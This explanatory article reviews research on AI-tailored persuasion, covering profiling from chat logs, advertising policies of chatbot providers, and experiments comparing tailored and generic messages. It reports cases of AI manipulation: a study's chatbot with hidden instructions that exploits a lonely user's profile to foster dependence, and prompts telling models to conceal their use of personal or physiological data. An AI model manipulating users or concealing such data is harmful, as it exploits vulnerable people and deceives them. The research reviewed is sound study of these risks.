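# Hyper-personalised persuasion by generative AI: targeted advertising, cloned voices and vulnerable users

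## What is hyper-personalised persuasion?

Hyper-personalised persuasion means using what a sender knows or guesses about one person to write the message most likely to change what that person believes or does. Advertisers, political campaigns, charities and fraudsters can all use it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems trained on text that power chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it much easier because they can write these messages and converse with the people who receive them.

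Suppose a company sells a sleep aid. One customer is a nurse on rotating shifts who has been searching online for blackout curtains. The company sends her a message explaining how soon the tablet takes effect and suggesting she take it straight after a night shift. Another customer lost his wife in the spring and has told a chatbot that he dreads going to bed. The company sends him a message describing how long the nights are in a quiet house and asking whether he wants to face another one without help. The tablet, the price and the evidence that it works are the same for both.

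The company has done two things that people often confuse. *Targeting* is choosing who sees a message. *Tailoring*, or personalisation, is changing a message to fit the person who sees it, and the stored or inferred facts it draws on make up that person's *profile*. A company that sent the same advert to every shift worker would be targeting without tailoring. *Microtargeting*, the usual word in politics, covers both and means sending small groups or individuals messages chosen or written from data about them. A *generic* message is one written without any information about its reader.

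A conversation differs from an advert because the widower can ask whether the tablets mix with his blood pressure medicine and get an answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much conversation adds to persuasion. In experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, LLMs argued for a position on a political issue. Some participants read a 200-word message from the model, while others talked with it. Talking was 41% more persuasive than reading the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive with its GPT-4.5. So when a chatbot that has someone's profile changes their mind, much of the effect may come from the conversation. A chatbot also gets information about people from what they type, even without a profile, so an experiment on tailored conversation can only show what a profile adds to that.

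### From market segments to single readers

The idea of fitting an argument to its listener goes back to Aristotle, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026). Twentieth-century marketers divided buyers into segments by age, income or neighbourhood and wrote an advert for each. In the 2010s some began to sort people by personality, inferred from the pages they "liked" on Facebook, and researchers published field tests of personality-matched adverts in 2017. The method became notorious the following year through Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged in 2019 that a personality quiz on Facebook had collected data from at least 250,000 American users and from 50 to 65 million of their friends, and that the firm turned the data into personality scores and matched them to US voter records. The FTC later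 found that the firm had deceived consumers, and Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty for its own privacy failures. The affair is poor evidence, however, that personality profiles win elections. After a three-year investigation, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), concluded that the firm had built its models mostly from off-the-shelf tools, that its own staff worried about what its leaders were telling the public about their influence, and that it took no part in the EU referendum campaign beyond some initial enquiries. The firm's claim to hold 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults may also have been exaggerated, according to ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims*.

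To personalise persuasion, a sender must find out what moves a person and then produce words that fit. The marketing scholars Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz (2026) call this the "identification-customization" challenge in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*. Even when the sender had a perfect profile of each customer, somebody used to have to write the messages, and a copywriter who spent twenty minutes on each of a million customers would need about 185 working years. An LLM brings the cost of each further message close to zero. It can also help with identification, because people confide in chatbots. In Kellogg Insight, Teeny calls this "the industrialization of influence", though he also thinks that a fully personalised online world has not arrived and that AI is, for now, more useful for targeting adverts than for tailoring them.

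Generative AI does more than lower the cost of persuasive writing. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper largely from Google DeepMind, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) say that a chatbot can adjust its approach with every reply and, over a long period of use, shift someone in steps too small to notice. They also say that humans review only a small fraction of what chatbots write.

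A tailored message may still fail to persuade. The guess about the reader can be wrong, which can make the message less effective than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly tailored messages did better than generic ones in only one.

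### Giving reasons and getting round them

Most people would object more to the widower's message than to the nurse's, and the usual explanation is based on how each message works. El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion as influencing someone's beliefs or actions in a way they could, at least in theory, resist. Coercion relies on incentives that nobody could be expected to resist, such as a threat of violence. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.

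If the figures in the nurse's message are right, they give her a reason to buy that she can check and weigh. The widower's message may contain no false statement, but it works by intensifying a dread he already feels, at the hour when he is least able to judge whether the tablet would relieve it. Telling him that stocks run out at midnight when the warehouse is full would be deception.

Philosophers have had trouble turning this contrast into a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the attempts. If manipulation must bypass reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then hardly anything qualifies, and guilt trips and peer pressure don't. An influential proposal by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defines it as hidden influence, but this excludes open manipulation, such as a teenager nagging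 a parent for a phone. Defining it as any non-rational influence is too broad, because that would include showing people graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, or wearing a clean shirt to a job interview. Other accounts treat manipulation as trickery, as pressure that falls short of coercion, or as either.

The most useful definition of manipulation for studying AI falls between the narrow and wide versions. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing *or weakening* a person's reasoning, rather than by giving reasons and evidence. This includes guilt trips and excludes wearing a clean shirt, though people can disagree about what counts as weakening. Real cases often mix manipulation with reasons and evidence, and an LLM can do both in one paragraph. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames a client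 about their body.

Manipulation can wrong a person even if it fails. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish process harm, the disrespect to someone's judgement that any manipulation involves, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests. EU law focuses mainly on outcomes. Honest reasons can also lead to bad results, as when someone follows sound advice to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

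Tailoring and manipulation are independent of each other. A shop can manipulate a million customers with the same "only three left" message, while a doctor who explains a drug in terms of the patient's own condition is tailoring honestly. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) therefore score personalisation separately from hidden intent and from the exploitation of weaknesses. They worry about cases that combine all three. In their example, a user tells a chatbot that they are alone and have no one to talk to. The chatbot has hidden instructions to increase dependence, and it uses the user's profile to find a weakness it can exploit. It mentions that it knows the user is introverted and offers itself as "the one place you come to".

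### Against what?

Every claim that AI is persuasive rests on a comparison, and researchers make three kinds. They can compare people who talked to a persuasive AI with people who encountered no persuasion, or compare AI with a human persuader. They can also give the same AI profiles of some participants but not others, and only this last comparison measures the effect of tailoring.

The answers can be far apart, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose four groups rate their willingness to try the sleep aid from 0 to 100.

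| What the group did | Average willingness afterwards |
|---|---|
| Chatted with an AI about gardening | 40 |
| Talked to a human salesperson | 46 |
| Talked to a sales chatbot without a profile | 50 |
| Talked to the same chatbot with a profile | 50.5 |

The chatbot with a profile raised willingness by 10.5 points compared with the gardeners, 4.5 points compared with the salesperson, and half a point compared with the same chatbot without the profile. The company could truthfully announce that its personalised chatbot raised willingness by 10.5 points, but the chatbot could achieve ten of those points without knowing anything about anybody in advance.

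In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that leading models shifted political opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with no persuasion. Giving the models information about the person added 0.43 of a point on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the personalisation methods they tested added more than one point.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders, with a gap of 0.02 of a standard deviation. Those studies tested models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and newer models have since become more persuasive than humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and elite competitive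 debaters by 4.6, even though the debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash bonuses. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its lead over debaters who had since been coached fell to zero. This suggests that the lead came from how much information the AI could present, which has little to do with knowing who it is talking to.

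A study can also mix the comparisons, for example by testing an AI that has a profile against a human who has none. If the AI is more persuasive, readers can't tell whether the advantage came from the profile or from the AI itself.

Even an average effect of half a point may be worthwhile to a seller who can tailor messages to ten million customers at almost no cost, and the effect on a few of those customers may be larger.

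### What counts as an effect

The points above are percentage points (pp), meaning the difference between two averages or two shares. On an attitude scale from 0 to 100, an effect of 10 pp means that the average rose by ten points. This does not necessarily mean that one person in ten changed sides, since everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a long way. In the contest with humans, Hackenburg and colleagues counted changes of side separately. Among people who began opposed to the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Percentages of an effect are easily confused with percentage points. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to argue with facts raised its effect from 8.34 to 10.60 pp, a gain of about 2.3 pp, or 27%.

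For yes-or-no outcomes such as a purchase, researchers often report an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who do not, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives a medical example. If 85% of patients survive on a drug and 70% survive on a placebo, the odds of survival are about 5.7 (85/15) and 2.3 (70/30), so the odds ratio is about 2.4. But a patient on the drug is 1.2 times as likely to survive. Readers and journalists tend to read the odds ratio as "2.4 times as likely", which *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* describes as a natural mistake even when researchers have worded their results carefully. The two figures are close when the outcome is rare, below about 10%, and the gap between them grows as the outcome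 becomes more common.

Experimenters also measure persuasion in different ways. The simplest is to ask readers how persuasive they found a message. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* scored adverts this way and sets out the dispute over the method. People who rate a message highly do tend to be the people it moves, but critics reply that this reflects differences between people, not between messages. Agreeable readers might rate every advert highly and shift a little after each, and we would still not know which advert works better. However, vaping-prevention adverts that participants rated as more persuasive did leave them less susceptible to vaping much later. It is safer to measure both ratings and effects, as *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) does. It cites experiments on charitable giving in which changes to a chatbot's emotional language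 or apparent personality altered trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

Persuading people to act is also different from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had LLMs urge people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In the second of two studies, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and across fifteen versions in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Of the eight strategies in the second study, arguing with facts was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly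 from people who already did.

Fifteen versions and eight strategies are too few data points to firmly rule out a modest correlation, and signing a petition takes little effort. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the extra half-point by which profiles shift political opinions. That half-point measures a change in attitudes, so it doesn't show how many more sleeping tablets an advertiser would sell by using a profile.

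## How does a generative system tailor a message to one person?

A system that tailors messages collects data about a person, infers a profile, writes candidate messages, chooses one, delivers it and learns from the response. Advertisers did much of this before LLMs existed, using machine learning to sort customers and predict their clicks. Generative AI writes the messages and also lets companies keep improving their persuasion, according to the Center for Digital Democracy, a US advocacy group.

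Studies of tailoring are hard to compare because their designs differ so much. In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, Teeny and Matz propose sorting them by how researchers gathered personal information, what kind of information it was, how they used it to fit the message and how they delivered the result. The information can come from questionnaires, from the traces people leave online, or from both. It can be demographic (age, sex), behavioural (clicks, posts) or psychological (values, beliefs, personality). Researchers can fit the message to one trait or several, and the message can be fixed or interactive.

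In the sleep-aid example, the nurse's advert uses a behavioural trace, her search for curtains, in a fixed text. The widower's advert uses psychological information, a fear he confided to a chatbot. According to Kellogg Insight, demographic facts may be too broad to help much, while more detailed knowledge should help more. For example, an advertiser might show a science-fiction fan a fantasy film without knowing that the fan can't stand dragons and elves. Most studies so far have matched messages to a single trait.

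### Collecting signals

The sleep-aid company can start with a customer's purchases, clicks and posts. If it advertises through a chatbot, the chatbot's owner may also have the customer's chat history and stored memories, which are facts the chatbot has saved from earlier conversations. Phones and watches can add data on tone of voice or heart rate.

Chat histories reveal a lot about the people who write them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the volunteers' messages contained personal information, and the typical user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history. For 212 Indian users, the researchers also had Google and YouTube records. Searches revealed more about religion and income, while chats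 revealed more about age, education and voting preference.

Several companies now use such conversations to choose adverts. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's text and voice conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to select the posts and adverts they see on its platforms. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might then see adverts for hiking boots. Fortune (2025) reported that users could not opt out and that the policy excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea "at least initially". In *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, Zoltan (2026) checked the companies' own pages on 6 December 2026 and found those three exclusions still in place.

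Meta says it does not show people adverts based on what they tell Meta AI about topics such as their health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin or trade union membership. Grief and loneliness are not on its published list. If the widower tells Meta AI that he can't sleep, Meta may treat this as a health matter and not use it to choose his adverts. It is less clear whether Meta would also exclude a remark that the house has been too quiet since the spring.

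Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, as well as what the user tells it. A daughter who asks it how to help her bereaved father could be adding to Meta's data about him.

Information also flows from shopping to the chatbot. Meta announced in *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) that purchases and other activity on outside websites, which it already used for adverts, would start to shape people's feeds and Meta AI's answers to them. The change was due in the US and some other countries in July 2026, and users can switch it off. If the nurse bought her blackout curtains from a shop that shares data with Meta, the purchase could affect what Meta AI says when she asks about sleep.

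Microsoft says generic adverts in its Copilot assistant depend on the current conversation, while personalised ones may also draw on past chats, saved memories and other Microsoft data. Microsoft does not show personalised adverts to users under 18. The table gives the position in early December 2026, as Zoltan describes it.

| Assistant | Do conversations shape adverts? |
|---|---|
| Meta AI | Yes, on Facebook and Instagram, outside the EU, UK and South Korea |
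| Microsoft Copilot | Yes, for signed-in users without a Microsoft 365 subscription |
| ChatGPT | Yes, on the Free and Go plans |
| Google's AI search answers | Yes, through the search itself and, with personalisation on, the user's Google advertising profile |
| Google's Gemini app | No adverts yet, and by default Google does not use the chats for advertising |
| Amazon's shopping assistant and Alexa+ | Both carry adverts, which draw on the user's Amazon activity |
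| Grok | Its owner promised advertisers paid placement in August 2025, but Zoltan found no launch |
| Claude and Perplexity | No adverts |

These policies mostly describe targeting, not tailoring.

### From signals to a profile

The system condenses a person's chat history into a profile, because the raw chats are too long and untidy to write from. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes one method, in which researchers took up to 100 of a participant's recent ChatGPT conversations and looked for recurring themes. An LLM then drew inferences about the person's identity, psychological traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals. The system compared each new inference with stored ones, merged duplicates, resolved contradictions and adjusted its confidence. Based partly on the widower's own statements and partly on the model's guesses, his profile might describe him as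 a retired, anxious man who lives alone, is awake at three most nights and wants to stop dreading the evening.

Language models' guesses about personality are weak. Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred these traits from Facebook posts. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.29 to 0.33 with people's own questionnaire scores, and another study of written texts found about 0.25 to 0.40. With a correlation of 0.3, a system would correctly sort about 60% of people into the more or less anxious half of the population, compared with 50% by chance. Newer models may do better.

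Demographic guesses are better on average, but they are wrong more often for some groups than for others. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users had openly described themselves and asked Meta's Llama 3.3 model to infer their country, gender and age bracket from the rest. The model's F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalise both false identifications and missed ones, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. It classified half of the women as men, and it placed about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, often the US or Britain. It put nobody aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket.

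The model explained its guesses using four stereotypes, associating technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with the young. If a 70-year-old widower asks a chatbot to fix his spreadsheet, the sleep-aid company might therefore record him as a 25-year-old man.

A model asked for personal detail tends to make it up when it has little data about the person. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people and set them six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's home. Another model checked every claim about the person against the three facts, and in a sample of 400 claims its verdicts agreed with a human's 95% of the time. The share of claims with no support ranged from about 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6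 to 49% for the worst model. On average, 10.5% of claims were stereotypes and 31.1% were inventions.

An unsupported claim may be true, and anyone asked to describe a home they know nothing about has to guess. The rate of unsupported claims was 58% for that task and 27% for choosing a present, which is closer to what an advertiser does. When the researchers instead asked the models to list what they could infer and give the evidence, fewer than 5% of the inferences were wrong. Much of the invention therefore comes from the request for fluent, personal prose. A company that knows only the nurse's job, her shifts and her curtains might get a warm paragraph about getting the children to school after a long night. If she has no children, she can tell that whoever wrote the message doesn't know her.

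### Writing the candidates

The system next gives an LLM the profile and asks for several messages. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, for example, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) told GPT-4 to act as a senior advertising specialist and write about a smartwatch, once for people who are "open to new experiences and artistic" and once for people who are "down-to-earth and traditional". They also told it to hide that it was using this information. GPT-4 described the watch as "a timepiece of art" for the artistic readers and wrote about quick access to health data, calls and payments for the traditional ones.

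In Xu and colleagues' first experiment, 189 people in China compared pairs of messages, some about a smartwatch and some about flu vaccination. The researchers tested two traits on each topic, and personality predicted which message people preferred in only one of the four combinations. Conscientious readers favoured the vaccine message written for conscientious people. For the watch, participants as a whole leaned towards the practical message over the artistic one. Xu and colleagues think GPT-4 changed the content along with the tone, so the artistic message left out most of the reasons people buy a smartwatch.

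They then listed the product's core features in the prompt and let only the style vary. Matching effects now appeared across several traits and topics. Some styles still appealed to nearly everyone, such as an outgoing tone for a music festival and a kindly one for a donation request. A careful sleep-aid company would therefore include the onset time, price and safety advice in every version, and test whether one style suits all its customers before paying to tailor anything.

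### Choosing one

Suppose the LLM has written n messages, m₁ to mₙ, for a customer with profile x. Let r(m, x) be the predicted response of that customer to message m, for example the chance of a purchase. The system sends

m\* = arg max r(mᵢ, x), for i = 1, …, n

where "arg max" means the message for which the prediction is highest. With invented numbers, the sleep-aid company's predictions might look like this:

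| Message | Chance that a shift worker buys | Chance that a bereaved customer buys |
|---|---|---|
| "Works soon after a night shift" | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| "Another long night in a quiet house?" | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Generic: price and trial results | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The nurse gets the message about shifts, and the widower gets the one about the quiet house. Compared with the generic message, tailoring gains 1.2 percentage points with her and 0.7 with him. The company can add rules, such as discarding any message that makes a false claim or mentions bereavement. Without such rules, the formula ranks messages only by the response the company has chosen to count. If the company counts purchases, the widower gets the message that deepens his dread, because that one sells best. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding to exploit grief.

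The table also shows how accurate a profile has to be for tailoring to help. Suppose the company knows that a customer is either a shift worker or bereaved, and puts the chance of bereavement at p. The expected response to the quiet-house message is 3.5p + 1.0(1 − p) per cent, which beats the generic message's 2.8% only if p is above 72%. The night-shift message beats it only if p is below 48%. Between those values, the company should send the generic message. A personality correlation of 0.3 provides a guess that is roughly 60% likely to be right. If the company guesses with that accuracy that the customer is bereaved, the quiet-house message has an expected response of 2.5%, which is worse than the generic one. If it guesses that the customer works shifts, the night-shift message has an expected response of 3.0%, which is slightly better. Sending the quiet-house message to the nurse by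 mistake would lower the expected response by 1.8 points, more than the 0.7 points gained by sending it to the widower. With these numbers, a wrong profile does worse than no profile, as happened with the wrongly tailored donation appeals.

A company with enough past sales can predict a customer's response from those of similar customers, or it can train a reward model, which predicts how well a reply will do. A cheaper method is to have an LLM simulate the customer's reaction. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, tested this on marketing data from several industries. The models predicted behaviour with 61.8% accuracy when given only the customer's age and gender, but accuracy fell to 52.7% with detailed profiles written by an LLM and 50.7% with profiles defined by experts.

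This seems to conflict with the expectation that more detailed information will make tailoring work better. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a possible reason in the models' internal representations of different people. These grew more alike as the researchers added education, decision style and background to the descriptions, and in one model the average distance between them shrank by nearly 60%. If r(m, x) hardly changes with x, the same message scores highest for almost everyone, and a company that has paid for detailed profiles still sends a generic advert. However, the study's profiles described typical customers of a brand, and a record of what one real person has bought and said might be more useful.

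### Delivering it and learning from the response

The company now picks a medium and a moment. It might text the nurse at the end of a shift, and a chatbot might mention the sleep aid when the widower opens it at three in the morning. Good timing can also make a message feel intrusive. Kellogg Insight warns that personalisation can backfire if people find it invasive or creepy, and an advert that reads "You finished at seven this morning" would make many nurses wonder who had been watching them. "For people who sleep by day" uses the same fact without revealing it. The smartwatch prompt applies this approach to every message by instructing the model to hide the personal information. This spares the reader some discomfort, but also makes it harder for her to notice that the message is tailored to her.

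The company uses each customer's response as a new signal. If the nurse buys, it can raise its estimate of how well night-shift messages work on people like her. If she ignores the advert, it can't tell whether she disliked the message or was asleep. The company also sees responses only to the messages it sends. If it always sends the widower the quiet-house message, it will never find out whether he would have bought sooner from a plain list of facts. It therefore has to try other messages on some customers to correct its predictions.

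A model may not correct the profile it stores about a user. In a small pilot with two fictional users, Sun and colleagues had models update a memory over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's memory grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125, and it kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. The models were instructed to retain earlier entries, which encouraged this growth, but the researchers saw no model withdraw an inference because the user had contradicted it.

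### Adapting to a heartbeat

In conversation, a chatbot can repeat the whole process at each turn, and it can use signals other than words. In November 2026, *Sensed but Not Told* tested whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive when it has readings from the listener's body. Twenty-four people recruited through a university wore a virtual-reality headset that measures heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes, in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held on a subject such as education or the cost of living.

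In two of the four conversations, the researchers gave the model the readings and told it to infer the person's state, adapt its tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, the model received neither the readings nor these instructions. The headset was the same in all four. Participants had one conversation of each kind before the researchers told them about the sensing, and one of each kind afterwards.

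Before they knew about the sensing, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). The change in their actual opinions was smaller and less certain. Across all four conversations, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale (0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved towards that side about twice as often with sensing (25 of 47 conversations) as without (12 of 46), an odds ratio of 3.2. One participant found the chatbot's points "quite valid" but kept the same opinion.

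After the disclosure, the advantage in ratings fell to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance, but the study found no clear sign that the effect on opinions had weakened. The disclosure may have made people think less of the chatbot without making them harder to persuade. A study of 24 people is too small to settle that, and because the disclosure always came halfway through, the drop in ratings may partly reflect the order of the conversations.

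It is also uncertain whether the information in the body signals made the model more persuasive. In a pilot, judges saw the model adapting to emotion in nearly every reply when it had both the readings and the instruction to use them, but in only 15% when it had the instruction alone, so the readings did change what it wrote. They also seem to have made it more assertive, since 68% of its replies in the main study contained a question with sensing, compared with 92% without. The researchers did not test whether the model had judged anyone's emotions correctly. A useful next experiment would be to give the model the same instruction with a stranger's heartbeat data. If it persuaded people just as well, the effect would have come from the change in style rather than from knowing how the listener felt.

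## Do tailored written messages persuade more than generic ones?

Tailored adverts and appeals sometimes persuade better than generic ones, but the gain is usually small, and two large political experiments showed no clear gain. The effect of using a reader's profile is simplest to study in written messages, because the reader can't reply and give the system more information.

Researchers expected tailored messages to persuade more even before LLMs could write them. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) cites a review of 702 experimental tests in which matching a message to its reader had a small average effect (r = 0.17). In 2024, three teams published tests of whether an LLM could produce the same benefit, and their results seemed to conflict.

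### Two successes and a null result

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants in total. They gave GPT-3 or ChatGPT short prompts such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", and measured participants' personalities or moral values with questionnaires. In the first sub-study, 120 people compared an iPhone advert written for extraverts with one written for introverts, and did the same for three other traits. The more extraverted they were, the more they preferred the extravert's advert. For each standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) that people scored higher in extraversion, their preference was 0.40 standard deviations stronger. When the researchers repeated the test with 471 people, this fell to 0.29. Openness and conscientiousness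 also predicted preferences both times, but agreeableness did not.

Across the seven sub-studies, 30 of the 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. But most of these effects come from comparing a message that fits the reader with one that doesn't. If extraverts prefer a lively advert to a quiet one, the lively one may have attracted them or the quiet one may have put them off, and Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which.

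Only their last sub-study included a generic advert. The researchers invited back people whose personalities they had measured six to nine months earlier, so the total of 1,788 counts these people twice. They found each person's most unusual trait and had ChatGPT write an advert to suit it. The 297 participants rated tailored and generic adverts for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike sneakers. Those who saw the tailored Rome advert first rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated the generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip (95% confidence interval roughly $5 to $230). When the researchers instead compared each person's answers to both adverts, the gap was $58. For the sneakers, tailoring added about $5 to what people said they would pay, which could be due to chance.

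Simchon and colleagues studied political adverts and a single trait, openness to experience. They calculated a matching score for each reader i and advert j:

Mᵢⱼ = | z(Oᵢ) − z(Aⱼ) |

Here Oᵢ is the reader's openness score from a questionnaire, and Aⱼ is a computer model's estimate of how much the advert would appeal to open people. The z means each score counts standard deviations above or below the average. If the reader's openness is one standard deviation above average and the advert's estimated appeal is one below, the score is 2. A perfect match scores 0, so a higher "matching" score means a worse match.

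Participants in Britain each rated ten adverts for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. With real Facebook adverts, each extra point of mismatch between the advert and the reader's level of openness lowered the rating by 0.07 in a sample of 440 people and 0.08 in a sample of 804. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite adverts for people high or low in openness, and tested each model's versions on about 800 people. Each point of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.01 for GPT-3's adverts, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and by 0.03 for ChatGPT's. A mismatch of 2 points would therefore lower the rating of a ChatGPT advert by only 0.06. Even these small effects may be overestimates, since the researchers chose the ten pairs from each model in which the two versions differed most.

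The researchers argue that small effects matter at scale. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would lead another 2,490 of every 100,000 readers to rate the advert above 3 out of 5, which the study counted as persuasion. The study did not measure whether anyone's political opinion changed, and it had no generic version of the AI-written adverts.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured opinions and compared tailored messages with a generic one in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They asked 8,587 people in the United States for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation, party and ideology. GPT-4 then wrote a 200-word argument for a position on one of four issues. Some participants read an argument tailored to between one and nine of their own facts, some read a generic argument,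 and some read one tailored to incorrect facts about them. A control group read nothing. The table shows how many percentage points higher support for the position was in each group than in the control group.

| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
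| Average, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Almost everyone already supported the position on renewable energy, so there was little room for any message to increase support. On average the generic message did best, but its lead of 1.4 points over the tailored one could be due to chance (P = 0.226). By a rough calculation from those figures, the true effect of tailoring could be anywhere from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.8. The experiment is strong evidence against a large gain from tailoring, but it can't rule out a small one, such as the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues later found in conversations.

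In the NATO experiment, the tailored messages beat the wrongly tailored ones by 4.7 points, but the generic message beat both. Without the generic message, the experiment would have shown a clear advantage for tailoring. Most of the comparisons by Matz and colleagues, and all of those by Simchon and colleagues, lack a generic message. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the findings, because a well-matched message can beat a badly matched one even when neither beats a generic message.

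Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three reasons why tailoring didn't help. The best argument may depend on the issue and have little to do with the reader. GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe. Even if it gets a group's typical opinion right, it may write for a stereotypical Democrat or churchgoer who resembles few real ones.

### Later tests

A year later, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reported much the same result with a different design. In two experiments, they questioned Americans before and after GPT-4 tried to change their minds about immigration (1,862 people) or politics in school classrooms (1,819 people). In each experiment, about 310 people read a generic message and a similar number read one tailored to their demographic details and political views. Both kinds of message generally moved opinions by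 about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups, and the tailored ones had no clear advantage. The researchers estimate that they could reliably have detected a difference of about 1.5 to 2 points.

The researchers also compared the tailored and generic messages that GPT-4 wrote. The wording differed noticeably, but when a model summarised the main argument of each message in one sentence, the summaries largely overlapped. This similarity helped them isolate the effect of customisation, but it means they did not test what happens when a profile leads the model to a better argument.

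The two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* measured donations to cancer charities. Each participant read six social media posts of up to 280 characters, each for a different charity, and could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus. The researchers sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Wrongly tailored posts were written for an opposite group, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and human writers wrote the other half.

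In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised the least. In the second, with 642 people, the average tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a wrongly tailored one. The gain from tailoring was about a quarter of a cent per post. Wrongly tailored posts raised almost as much as generic ones this time, but they still received fewer likes.

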